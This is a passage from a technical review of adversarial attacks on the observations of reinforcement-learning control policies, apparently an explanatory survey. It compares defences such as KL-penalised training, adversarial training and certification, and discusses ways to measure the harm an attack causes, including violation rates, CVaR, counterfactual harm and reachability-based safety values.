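loss = PPO loss + λ · average over visited s of [ max over ŝ in B(s) of KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) ) ]

The policy first acts on true observations while the algorithm records the states it visits. An inner search then approximates the maximum divergence in each of those states. The algorithm adjusts the network to raise the reward and reduce the divergence the search found, then repeats the cycle with the new policy.

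Suppose the car is 3 metres from the stop line and the policy sets the brake to 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The search finds that a false reading of 3.4 metres lowers the mean to 0.5. The KL divergence is 4.5, so with λ = 0.1 this state contributes a penalty of 0.45. The update can reduce the penalty by making the policy brake harder at 3.4 metres or less hard at 3 metres. In the version Liu and colleagues used, the action distribution for the true reading is a fixed target, so the penalty acts only on the response to the false reading.

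The inner search is the MAD attack, run for ten steps with added noise. Training can instead use convex relaxation to compute an upper bound on the largest possible KL divergence, and then lower that bound. Zhang and colleagues tried six values of the weight λ between 0.003 and 1. The policy stays sensitive to tampering if λ is too small and comes close to ignoring its sensors if λ is too large.

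### Robots that keep more of their reward

Zhang and colleagues compared PPO with this penalty, which they called SA-PPO, to ordinary PPO on their three walking robots. The table gives average rewards for the version that used the noisy search. The strongest attack is whichever of five lowered the reward most.

| Robot | PPO, no attack | PPO, strongest attack | SA-PPO, no attack | SA-PPO, MAD | SA-PPO, strongest attack |
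|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 734 | 3523 | 2997 | 1403 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 914 | 4912 | 4756 | 2468 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 884 | 6624 | 6586 | 6074 |

SA-PPO did better than PPO on all three robots. On Humanoid, it lost 8% of its reward to the strongest attack, while PPO lost 83%. Each robot was trained at least 15 times with each method, and most of the SA-PPO policies kept more reward under attack than the PPO policies did.

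Testing only with MAD makes the gains look larger. On Hopper, SA-PPO lost 15% of its reward to MAD but 60% to the strongest attack. On Walker2d, it lost 3% to MAD and 50% to the strongest attack. MAD is a poor test of this defence because it searches for the same changes in action that the training suppresses.

The convex relaxation version is the only one that lowers a true upper limit on the divergence, but it earned less reward under the strongest attack on all three robots (1224, 2076 and 4690). Each figure comes from one trained policy, so the difference may not be reliable.

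Zhang and colleagues also added a penalty on action changes to DDPG, an algorithm that trains deterministic policies. For these policies, they also computed an upper limit on how far the actions could move. The limit was a few times smaller than for the baselines on all five tasks, and the reward under the strongest attack rose on all five. With convex relaxation, a policy balancing a pendulum kept its full reward of 1000, while the undefended one kept 92. Smaller action changes went with smaller losses, but the losses were not small on every task. The defended Hopper policy still lost 62% of its reward.

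### Testing with thousands of attackers

A defence can look strong because nobody has attacked it well enough. In September 2026 Andam and colleagues tested eight training methods on three robots, using 2,328 attackers for each combination of method and robot. Of these, 1,296 used PA-AD, 432 used Robust Sarsa, and 600 used SA-RL, which trains a second policy to choose the false observations. Every attacker had different settings and ran for 1,000 episodes. Earlier evaluations had used far fewer, such as 30, 50 or 216.

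The KL penalty has been tested alone and together with two methods that account for consequences. Radial trains on a pessimistic version of the policy, which gives better-than-average actions the lowest probability an attacker could force on them and worse-than-average actions the highest. WocaR-RL estimates each action's return if the attack continues, and steers the policy towards actions with high estimates.

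Each table cell gives the return without an attack, then the lowest return under the three types of attack. The last three rows use a learned penalty weight.

| Training method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 4903 / 3796 | 3555 / 1129 | 6129 / 401 |
| WocaR-RL | 5666 / −89 | 3317 / 596 | 6403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL with KL penalty | 4786 / 4397 | 3147 / 1151 | 4800 / 4444 |
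| Radial | 4054 / 4028 | 3487 / 859 | 3114 / 543 |
| Radial with KL penalty | 5272 / 4614 | 2877 / 1054 | 4588 / 3977 |
| RaC-SA | 4983 / 4802 | 2276 / 1074 | 5763 / 3866 |
| RaC-Radial | 5903 / 3728 | 2617 / 1487 | 5585 / 4644 |
| RaC-Mono | 5335 / 4670 | 2782 / 1157 | 4434 / 1603 |

On Walker2d, the return of a policy trained with the divergence penalty alone fell from 6129 to 401 under attack. With WocaR-RL alone, the return under attack was 185, and with both it was 4444. This fits the bounds that Andam and colleagues derived, which limit the loss by a term for the value of the actions plus a term for the divergence, so reducing only one term can leave the other large. On Hopper, however, the penalty alone did about as well as either combination.

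The figure of 401 is an average over the middle half of the episodes, and the standard deviation is about 2,100, so some episodes must have gone much better. The comparison includes no undefended policy, so it can't show how much the penalty helped on its own. Andam and colleagues also selected policies for high return without an attack before looking at robustness, which could favour policies with a weak penalty and so understate the penalty's benefit.

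### Learning the weight of the penalty

Most methods fix λ before training. Andam and colleagues instead set a tolerated loss Δ, such as 20% of the current return, and change the weight after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max( 0, λ + ν (C − Δ) )

Here ν is a step size and C is an upper bound on the return an attack could remove. The weight rises while C exceeds the tolerated loss and falls otherwise. In RaC-SA, C is the average total variation (TV), estimated from KL, multiplied by the constant from the corrected bound. RaC-Radial adds the advantage term. RaC-Mono, which is related to WocaR-RL, instead has the constraint that the worst-case return should not fall from one update to the next.

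RaC-SA kept a reward of 3866 on Walker2d, nearly ten times the fixed penalty's 401. It kept about 1,000 more than the fixed penalty on HalfCheetah and slightly less on Hopper. RaC-SA penalises only divergence, so the fixed penalty's collapse on Walker2d was not an unavoidable result of ignoring consequences. RaC-SA also rescales the penalty's gradient to match the reward's, so the learned weight may not account for all of the improvement.

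Training a policy with a tolerated loss does not guarantee that its loss will stay within that limit. The Hopper policy trained with a 20% tolerance lost 53% of its return, and the Walker2d policy trained with a 10% tolerance lost 33%. The comparison is only approximate because the tolerance applies to discounted return and these percentages apply to whole episodes. Andam and colleagues expect some violations because they leave out terms for how much the policy changes in each update.

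The large constant in C also makes the limit on divergence very strict. At γ = 0.99, a tolerance of 20% requires an average TV of at most 0.001, even for a policy that earns the maximum reward at every step. With TV estimated from KL, that allows a single normally distributed action to shift by at most 0.002 standard deviations. Training may never bring TV that low, in which case the weight keeps rising and the chosen tolerance hardly affects it. That might explain why the results for different tolerances follow no clear pattern. Under Robust Sarsa, the RaC-Radial policy for HalfCheetah scored 888 with a tolerance of 10%, 4680 with 20% and 3769 with 50%.

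### Defended policies and safety limits

Liu and colleagues added the KL penalty to PPO-Lagrangian and compared it with another defence, adversarial training. In adversarial training, an attacker alters the observations while the policy collects experience, and the policy learns from the resulting reward and cost. They trained one set of policies under the maximum-cost attack and another under the maximum-reward attack.

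Each cell below shows the reward without an attack, then the highest average cost under any of the five attacks used earlier on undefended policies. The cost limit during training was 5.

| Task | Undefended | KL penalty | Trained under maximum cost | Trained under maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 / 184.1 | 534 / 13.8 | 506 / 0.0 | 498 / 0.0 |
| Drone-Run | 346 / 79.0 | 339 / 56.9 | 263 / 13.5 | 226 / 6.6 |
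| Ant-Run | 703 / 120.7 | 700 / 122.7 | 615 / 5.3 | 596 / 1.6 |
| Car-Circle | 447 / 89.2 | 436 / 126.3 | 270 / 9.0 | 275 / 2.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 / 42.0 | 600 / 72.8 | 310 / 11.2 | 358 / 12.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 / 80.6 | 198 / 82.2 | 122 / 9.0 | 123 / 5.7 |

The penalty worked well on Car-Run, where it cut the cost under the maximum-reward attack from 184 to 12. It made almost no difference to the two ants. On Car-Circle it made the policy easier to harm, raising the cost under the maximum-cost attack from 39 to 126. This may be because the attack badly disrupts the undefended car, while the car trained with the penalty keeps driving well enough for the attacker to hold it outside the safe zone.

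Adversarial training lowered the highest cost on every task. On Ant-Run, training under the maximum-cost attack reduced it from 121 to about 5, while the reward without an attack fell from 703 to 615. Reward fell much more on the Circle tasks. A test with another algorithm, FOCOPS, suggests such a loss isn't inevitable. Training under the maximum-reward attack kept the reward without an attack on Car-Circle at about 305, while the highest cost under the three attacks tested fell from 49 to under 2.

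In theory, a policy that stays within the cost limit under the strongest maximum-cost attack stays within it under every allowed attack. But the attacks used in training only approximate the strongest one. On Drone-Run, the policy trained under the maximum-cost attack had a cost of 3.0 under that attack but 13.5 under the maximum-reward attack.

Adversarial training can also fail completely. When Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies under attack, their Hopper policies earned a reward of at most 174 even without an attacker. Liu and colleagues started with a small perturbation budget and increased it gradually, because a strong attacker early in training can keep the policy from exploring. They also used different attacks, so the gradual budget may not fully explain the difference in results.

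### Smaller changes or more room

Smoothness may not be enough to make a policy safe. In the earlier example, a car cruised at 48 km/h under a limit of 50, and an attack with a KL of 0.5 per step raised its speed to 53. If the penalty halved the shift in throttle, the KL would fall by three quarters, to 0.125, but the car would still settle at 50.5 km/h and break the limit at almost every step. A car that cruises at 44 km/h would settle at 49, below the limit, even under the full shift with a KL of 0.5.

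The Car-Run results follow this pattern, if reward again serves as a rough guide to speed.

| Policy | Reward, no attack | Reward, maximum-cost attack | Rise | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 561 | 625 | 11% | 184.0 |
| KL penalty | 534 | 567 | 6% | 13.8 |
| Trained under maximum cost | 506 | 553 | 9% | 0.0 |

The adversarially trained car seems to have sped up more under attack than the car trained with the penalty, but it had zero cost because it started from a lower speed. Slower driving probably also explains part of the penalty's success. On Ant-Run, the maximum-reward attack raised the penalised policy's reward by only 3%, with a cost of 123. The same attack raised the adversarially trained policy's reward by 10%, with a cost of 5.

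The KL penalty does not reward the policy for keeping a margin from the limit, or encourage it to be smoother in dangerous states than in harmless ones. The training objective pushes the policy towards the limit, because the best permitted policy lies there.

The penalty might also weaken a reaction that safety requires. Suppose a car can coast until it is 3 metres from a stop line but must then brake hard, and an attacker can change the distance reading by half a metre. The policy can lower the penalty by starting to brake earlier, or by braking less sharply within the 3 metres and rolling over the line. A reward for progress favours the second option. The cost signal may have prevented this in the tests by Liu and colleagues, where the average cost without an attack stayed within the limit on all six tasks.

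Liu and colleagues also tried using the cost-seeking attacks inside the penalty. The inner search found the false observation with the highest expected cost or reward, and the penalty reduced the KL divergence between the policy's responses to that observation and to the true one. This worked fairly well on Car-Run, but with the maximum-reward version the drone earned a reward of 0.3 instead of 346 on the Run task, and with either version the ant earned less than 1 on the Circle task. The researchers explain that the penalty makes the policy respond to a promising observation as it would to a less promising one, which discourages exploration of high-reward states. The same attacks were useful when the policy could learn from their consequences.

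Making a policy more random also lowers KL, but it did not make the policy safer in a further test by Liu and colleagues, who used SAC-Lagrangian, an algorithm that rewards randomness. On Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack produced a cost of 168 at the highest weight on randomness and 42 at the lowest. The policy with the lowest weight also earned less reward without an attack, so it may have been safer because it drove more slowly.

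### Attacks that leave something to learn

An attack of fixed strength can be too weak in most states and too strong in a few. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a narrow bridge. In open country an agent can recover even if it can hardly see, but if it loses its observations on the bridge it will fall however long it trains. They therefore set the strength of the attack separately in each state, according to how much return is still achievable:

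Q under this attack ≥ Q under the worst attack + α (Q without attack − Q under the worst attack)

Each Q assumes the best policy for its conditions. If the return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one, α = 0.6 means the attack must leave a return of at least 68 achievable. The best policy is unknown in practice, so the method uses a copy of the current policy that updates more slowly. A critic takes the attack strength as an input and estimates the resulting return. The algorithm checks 40 strengths, finds the largest that meets the condition, and draws the actual strength at random, usually below that value.

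Schott and colleagues tested this on HalfCheetah with three training runs per setting. Policies trained at a fixed attack strength coped well only with attacks of about that strength. Training at random strengths protected against a wider range of attacks, but the policy trained with α = 0.6 earned more reward at every strength tested, including zero.

The experiments measured only return, so a policy that gets a higher return under these attacks could still break a safety limit. In theory, the method also doesn't make the agent more cautious if the worst attack removes all reward everywhere. The condition then preserves the ranking of the agent's options, so a risky route that was best without an attack remains best. With milder worst cases, the agent can learn to prefer a safer route. At α = 0.6, it does so only if that route gains at least about 1.5 units of return in the worst case for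 every unit it loses without an attack.

### Certificates for unchanged actions

Convex relaxation can also prove that an action will not change. Zhang and colleagues did this for DQN agents, which always take the action with the highest score. Their penalty for these agents keeps the top action's score above the others under every allowed perturbation, instead of using a KL divergence. The certification rate is the share of steps at which no perturbation within the budget can change the action.

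| Game | Certification rate | Score, no attack | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | 100% | 30 | 30 |
| BankHeist | 98.4% | 1235 | 1235 |
| RoadRunner | 47.5% | 44638 | 44678 |

At a rate of 100%, the attack cannot change any action, so the attacked episode is identical to the clean one and the attack can do no harm by any measure. This guarantee covers only the episodes that were checked, and a game that unfolds differently needs its own check.

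The guarantee weakens quickly when fewer than 100% of actions are certified. If 98.4% are certified, an agent meets an uncertified action about once every 63 steps. If the attack changes that action, the game may enter states that the clean episode never visited, where the earlier certificates don't apply. But an uncertified action may still withstand an attack. The attacks tested didn't reduce the RoadRunner agent's performance, although fewer than half of its actions were certified.

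For continuous actions, a certificate limits how far an attack can move the action. It might prove that no allowed perturbation turns the wheel by more than 0.5°, but it doesn't show whether 0.5° at every step would take the car off the road. It also doesn't check whether the unattacked action is safe, so a policy that always speeds could have a perfect certificate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that for most reinforcement learning tasks, the environment is too complex to derive a certified reward from limits on actions.

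## Which measures capture harm more directly?

The most direct way to test an attack is to run the attacked policy in closed loop and record what happens. Unlike action divergence, this requires a simulator or a real robot, and the evaluator still has to decide what to count and what to compare it with. Less demanding measures score each decision by its predicted consequences.

### Counting violations

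Episode cost equals the violation rate per step multiplied by the number of steps, so ending an episode early lowers it. Fan and colleagues met this problem on Drone-Circle when they tested their attack, which is based on recordings of safe behaviour. Between the smallest and largest budgets, the cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%. The average episode cost rose from 27.2 at a budget of 0.01 to 54.8 at 0.05, then fell to 43.2 at 0.10, so judging by episode cost alone would make the attack seem milder at 0.10 than at 0.05.

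The violation rate divides total cost by total steps, which removes the effect of episode length. But in the MetaDrive test the cost signal covers only speed, so a car that leaves the road at step 40 without ever speeding has a violation rate of zero. An evaluator therefore also needs to know how many drives ended early, and why.

In their trial with a physical robot, Fan and colleagues combined the two by counting every step remaining after the robot left the track as a violation. When the attacker had only a substitute policy, the median segment lasted 93 of 300 steps, so the remaining 207 steps alone put its violation rate at 69%. Leaving the track at step 290 would add only 3%, although it is just as serious.

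Counting steps also ignores severity. If the limit is 50 km/h, a car at 51 km/h and a car at 90 km/h both add 1 to the count at each step. Recording the highest speed, or the speed at impact, would distinguish them. A collision at 50 km/h involves 25 times the energy of one at 10 km/h. Combining minor and major violations into one number requires deciding how many scrapes equal one serious injury, so some papers, such as *ANNIE*, sort violations into levels instead.

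### Severe drives and near misses

The average cost can be low even when a few drives go terribly. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst drives, and the evaluator chooses what share of drives to include. Suppose two attacks are each tested on 100 drives. The first causes a cost of 5 in every drive, and the second causes a cost of 100 in five drives and none in the rest. Both attacks have an average cost of 5, but the CVaR over the worst 5% of drives is 5 for the first and 100 for the second.

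| | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 5 | 5 |
| CVaR, worst 20% of drives | 5 | 25 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of drives | 5 | 100 |

Both attacks keep the average cost at the limit of 5 that Liu and colleagues used in training. Their Car-Circle result under the MAD attack probably resembled the second column. But CVaR needs a lot of data. The worst 5% of 50 drives is only two and a half drives, so one more crash could change the value greatly.

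Margins such as time to collision record near misses, which are more common than crashes. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the closing speed, so a car 20 metres behind a lorry and closing at 5 metres per second has a time to collision of 4 seconds. The smallest value over a drive shows how close the car came to a crash, assuming that both vehicles would have kept their speeds. But if the car follows 2 metres behind the lorry at the same speed, the time to collision is infinite, even though the car will hit the lorry if the lorry brakes.

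Signal temporal logic (STL) is a formal language for requirements that apply over time, such as "always keep a gap of at least 2 metres". Its robustness score measures how comfortably a drive meets a requirement, or how badly it fails. For this one,

robustness = min over t of [ gap(t) − 2 ]

If a car must always keep a gap of at least 2 metres, its robustness score is the smallest gap during the drive minus 2, so a smallest gap of 3 metres scores 1 and a smallest gap of 1.5 metres scores −0.5. For "eventually", the score uses the maximum over time instead of the minimum. Two requirements joined by "and" get the lower of their two scores, so the analyst has to choose a common scale if one is a gap in metres and the other is a speed in km/h. The minimum over time also ignores duration, so a car whose gap falls to 1.5 metres for one step gets the same score as a car that stays at 1.5 metres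 for the whole drive.

A wide margin in ordinary driving may help a policy withstand an attack. Fan and colleagues attacked Car-Run policies trained with FOCOPS. These policies drove more slowly than their main policy and earned returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the main policy. The slower policies had no cost at attack budgets up to 0.10. At a budget of 0.20, their cost was between 29 and 68, compared with 257 for the main policy.

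### Running the same drive twice

Some of the harm in an attacked drive would have happened anyway. If the road is icy, the car might have skidded even with perfect sensors. To find the effect of the attack, an evaluator can run the simulator twice from the same starting state and random seed, once with the attack and once without, and subtract the second outcome from the first.

Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, gives the variance of the average difference over n pairs as

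( σ₁² + σ₀² − 2ρ σ₁ σ₀ ) / n

where σ₁ and σ₀ are the standard deviations with and without the change under test, and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes across seeds. Suppose that cost has a standard deviation of 10 in both conditions and the evaluator runs 50 drives in each. With separate seeds, the standard error of the difference is 2. With shared seeds and a correlation of 0.9, it is 0.63, and reaching that precision without pairing would take ten times as many drives.

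Sharma tested pairing on a simulated economy, where the intervention was a universal basic income instead of an attack. Over 22 seeds, the correlations between paired runs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. In one comparison, the confidence interval for the effect on output per person was ten times as wide without pairing. Attacks may give lower correlations, because a car that leaves the road early then has little in common with the unattacked car in the paired run. If the correlation is negative, pairing makes the estimate less precise.

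Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same circumstances. Once the attacked car takes another route, the simulator may draw its random numbers in a different order and produce different traffic. Separate random streams for traffic, weather and the policy's own choices reduce this problem. Runs on a physical robot can't be repeated exactly. Fan and colleagues compared runs from the same session and ended each session with a run without an attack.

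### When the average effect is zero

Suppose an attack makes a car keep further to the left. Without the attack, the car hits something on its right in 3 of 100 drives. With the attack, it avoids those collisions but hits something on its left in 3 of the other drives. The attack has caused three collisions, but the average number of collisions per drive is unchanged.

The collision rates with and without the attack don't determine how often the attack causes a collision. If both rates are 3%, the attack may have caused anywhere from zero to three collisions per 100 drives. *WhatIf* (Yang, Sun and Zhao, 2026) proves the general result for robots that choose between actions. Data on each action's outcomes, however plentiful, determine the average effect of switching from one action to another but not the probability that switching makes a particular outcome worse. That probability depends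 on how the two actions' outcomes are related in the same situation, and nobody ever observes both.

A simulator can produce the outcomes with and without the attack, but the evaluator has to decide how to link their randomness. At the junction with crossing traffic, the attack lowers the probability of braking from 0.99 to 0.89. Suppose the simulator draws one number between 0 and 1 for each pair of runs, and the car brakes if the number is below its braking probability. The attack then turns braking into driving on in 10% of pairs and never does the reverse. If the simulator instead draws a separate number for each run, the attack seems to cause driving on in 10.9% of pairs and prevent it in 0.9%. The average effect is 10 percentage points under both methods.

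With recorded data there is no second run. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define two measures for such data, based on the outcome Y(a) that an action a would give and the outcome Y(a′) that a reference action a′ would give in the same state:

Harm Rate = P( Y(a) < Y(a′) )

Harm Value = E[ max( 0, Y(a′) − Y(a) ) ]

The paper illustrates the problem with four imaginary patients who each choose between surgery and medication twice. Always choosing surgery gives the highest total outcome, 30, but in half of the decisions the patient would have done better with medication. Switching to medication for the second decision lowers the total to 29 but also lowers the harm rate from a half to a quarter.

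To estimate the Harm Rate from records, Li and colleagues assume a correlation ρ between the two outcomes. If both are normally distributed, the Harm Rate is

Φ( ( r(a′) − r(a) ) / √( σ(a)² + σ(a′)² − 2ρ σ(a) σ(a′) ) )

where r is the average outcome, σ is its standard deviation and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose an attack raises the average outcome by 1 unit, and the standard deviation is 2 with or without it. The attack makes things worse in 36% of cases if the correlation is zero, and in 13% if it is 0.9. The records can't show which is right, so Li and colleagues recommend trying a range of values.

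They did this with records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. Adding a penalty for harm cut a treatment policy's estimated harm rate from 27% to 12%, but also lowered its outcome score from 6.06 to 5.32. Assuming a correlation of 1 instead of zero raised the harm rate under the penalty only to 13%. This test may understate how much the assumption matters, because they report exactly the same rate at every correlation for the policy without the penalty, even though the formula depends on the correlation.

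Both measures also compare only the immediate outcomes of a decision. If a tampered reading makes a car change lanes and this leads to a crash ten seconds later, neither measure records any harm at the lane change.

### Two definitions of harm

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define the harm of an action by comparing it with a default action:

harm = E[ max( 0, U* − U ) ]

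U is the utility of what happened, and U* is the utility that the default action would have produced in the same circumstances. Benefit is the expression for harm with U and U* swapped, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility. If the default is "no attack" and each collision counts as a loss of 1, the attack that pushes the car to the left has an expected harm and an expected benefit of 0.03 each per drive.

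Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms 10% of patients, because half of those it kills would have recovered on their own.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default utility, which is roughly what the person could reasonably expect. An act harms someone if the outcome is worse than this default and the act caused it in place of a better outcome. The test for causation allows the analyst to hold some facts fixed as they actually were. For example, tampered readings might steer a car into a barrier a second before a lorry would have hit it and caused the same injuries. Comparing paired runs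 with and without the attack would show no difference in outcome, and so no harm. But if we hold fixed the fact that the lorry never hit the car, the passengers would have been unhurt without the attack, so under this definition the attack harmed them.

Richens and colleagues reach the same conclusion in such cases with a second version of their definition, which includes only selected causal paths. Beckers and colleagues object that this gives the analyst too much freedom, because no rule determines which paths to select.

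The two groups also disagree about the treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment, and take being cured as the default. They conclude that the first treatment harms 16% of patients, because it leaves 20% to die and the second treatment would have cured four fifths of them. The second treatment harms 20%, because it causes every death that follows it. They reject "no treatment" as the default because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody.

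Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline, and the analyst can choose a different one for a different question. They also argue that the causal account finds harm where there is none. In their counterexample, an officer leaves a soldier to drown while two enemy marksmen watch. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot if he doesn't. The soldier dies either way. But the causal account counts the officer's inaction as harm, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed that the first marksman didn't fire.

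The causal account can also be hard to compute. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an act caused harm is intractable in general, though they expect real cases to involve few variables. A simulated drive with continuous steering and a thousand steps involves many.

For attacks on sensors, the two accounts should usually agree, because "no tampering" is the obvious comparison and people are entitled to expect it. They can differ over small losses. If an attack delays a delivery by two minutes but it still arrives on time, the delay is a small harm under Richens and colleagues' definition, but no harm under the causal account if the default is a punctual delivery.

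The baseline is harder to choose when the unattacked policy is itself dangerous. If the car always speeds, an attack that doesn't change its speed does no harm compared with the clean run, but the attacked car may still be much more dangerous than a careful driver. The available options matter too. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary vehicle in 8 seconds. Its driver is allowed 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence, which injures him less than the collision would have. If the only options were the fence and the collision, the car harmed him but prevented something worse. If it could also have alerted him, and he would have avoided both, preventing the collision no longer justifies the harm.

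Adding up harm over many people also leaves out how the harm is distributed. *Quantifying Harm* compares a policy that is certain to injure one particular person with a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same injury. The expected harm is equal, but most people find the first policy worse. An attack that always endangers the same pedestrian crossing might therefore deserve a higher score than one that spreads the same number of injuries across a city.

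### Scoring a single decision with a cost critic

Simulating whole drives takes time, and a cost critic can predict their consequences instead. Let Q꜀(s, a) be the expected future cost after action a in state s. The change caused by a false observation ŝ is

ΔQ꜀ = Σ [ π(a | ŝ) − π(a | s) ] Q꜀(s, a)

The critic must receive the true state, not the false observation.

Suppose the expected future cost is 0.2 in either lane, 0.1 after braking at the junction and 10.1 after driving on. The harmless lane change moves 0.98 of the probability between two equally good actions, so its score is zero. The attack at the junction moves 0.10 of the probability to an action that is worse by 10, so its score is 1.0. KL divergence instead ranks the lane change higher. The score can also be negative, as it would be for an attack that made the car more likely to brake at the junction.

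A single score leaves out the later steps of an attack, but summing the changes in the critic's cost estimate over the whole drive includes them. By the performance difference lemma, if the critic is exact for the clean policy, the discounted sum of these changes, averaged over attacked drives, equals the increase in expected discounted cost.

Learned critics make errors, which matter most when the divergence is large. Suppose the critic wrongly rates the right-hand lane as worse by 0.5. The lane change then scores 0.49, about half the score of the attack at the junction. An equal error in the value of driving on would change the junction's score by only 0.05, because the attack moves less probability there. Attacked cars also reach states that are rare in the critic's training data. That may be why Liu and colleagues' maximum-reward attack lowered the reward on Drone-Circle.

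A rougher alternative is to weight the divergence by how dangerous each state is. The weight can be the gap between the highest and lowest Q꜀ in the state. Multiplying this gap by total variation (TV) gives zero for the lane change and 1.0 for the junction, and the product is an upper limit on the size of ΔQ꜀. The weight could also come from other sources, such as the scores Ciftci and colleagues trained to show where small errors make a robot fail. But a weight on the state can't show whether a change is for the better. If an attack raised the probability of braking at the junction from 0.89 to 0.99, the gap multiplied by TV would also be 1.0.

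### Distance from the point of no return

A car can be doomed before it breaks any rule. Reachability analysis, a method from control theory, identifies the states from which no controller could avoid failure. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, define the safety value of a state as

V(s) = max over controls of [ min over time of l(s) ]

where l is the distance to the nearest failure state and is negative inside the failure region. V is therefore the smallest distance to failure on the best path the car could still take. If V is zero or more, some sequence of actions keeps the car safe. If it is negative, none does.

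A car is heading for a wall at 14 metres per second, with no room to steer around it. The car can brake at 7 metres per second squared, so it needs 14² / (2 × 7) = 14 metres to stop. At 15 metres from the wall, V is 1 metre. If an attack makes the car coast for a tenth of a second, it covers 1.4 metres and V falls to −0.4. A collision is now certain, but a cost signal that counts only collisions would stay at zero until the car hits the wall, which may be another second later.

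An evaluator can score the attack by comparing V after the clean action with V after the attacked one. For agents with camera input, *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) learns a reachability value for each action from the agent's internal state, so the evaluator could compare the two actions' values directly.

Exact safety values are available only for small problems. Wang and colleagues use the example of a car on a small track throughout, with five state variables: two for position and one each for heading, speed and turning rate. They recommend solving the equations numerically when there are few variables and a formula for the dynamics, and using neural networks when there are many variables. If the system is available only as a black-box simulator, reinforcement learning can estimate the values.

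Learned values can mark unsafe states as safe. Jang and Xiao (2026), in *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows*, point out that this can happen when a network covers many arrangements of obstacles and the current one is rare. They design their method so that its remaining errors make it too cautious instead.

A positive value also guarantees safety only if the car responds in the best possible way, which a policy with false observations may not do. If the attack continues, the car can hit the wall even from a state where V is 10 metres. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) therefore extends the analysis to the controller's own behaviour when its estimate of the state is uncertain, which is closer to what an evaluator of attacks needs to know.

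### What the measures require

| Measure | What it requires | What it adds to divergence | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action divergence | The policy, plus true and false observations | (the starting point) | It ignores consequences |
| Episode cost and violation rate | Closed-loop runs and a cost signal | Violations that actually happened | Drives end early, or the signal omits a harm |
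| CVaR of cost | Many closed-loop runs | Severe but uncommon drives | A few drives determine the value |
| Time to collision, STL robustness | Closed-loop runs and stated requirements | Near misses | A brief low point can determine the score |
| Harm compared with the clean run | Paired simulator runs and a utility for each outcome | Harm caused, separate from harm prevented | The baseline is open to dispute |
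| Change in cost-critic prediction | A cost critic and the true state | The direction and seriousness of each change | The critic can be wrong in unfamiliar states |
| Divergence weighted by danger | A danger score for each state | Less weight on harmless changes | It ignores direction |
| Change in safety value | Defined failure states and a model or simulator | Failures that have become unavoidable | It assumes the best possible response |

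Every alternative in the table depends on someone first defining what counts as bad, through a cost signal, a utility or a list of failure states. Even paired runs and safety values miss any harm that this definition leaves out. For example, if it leaves out the driver behind, a needless emergency stop counts as safe by most of these measures.

The main practical obstacle to measuring outcomes is that harmful events are rare. Suppose an attack doubles the probability of a collision from 0.001 to 0.002 per drive. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 23,500 drives with the attack and as many without it. If the evaluator runs each drive both with and without the attack, and every drive that ends in a collision without it also ends in one with it, about 7,800 pairs are enough. An attack that raises the probability to 0.5 would be obvious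 within a few drives.

A search can find failures with fewer runs. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that lets testers apply search methods to a trained policy, for instance to find starting altitudes and fuel levels from which a simulated spacecraft crashes. A crash found this way shows that failure is possible, but crashes can be far more common in the search than in ordinary use because the search picks starting conditions that lead to them. To estimate the crash rate in ordinary use, the evaluator also has to know how often those conditions occur.
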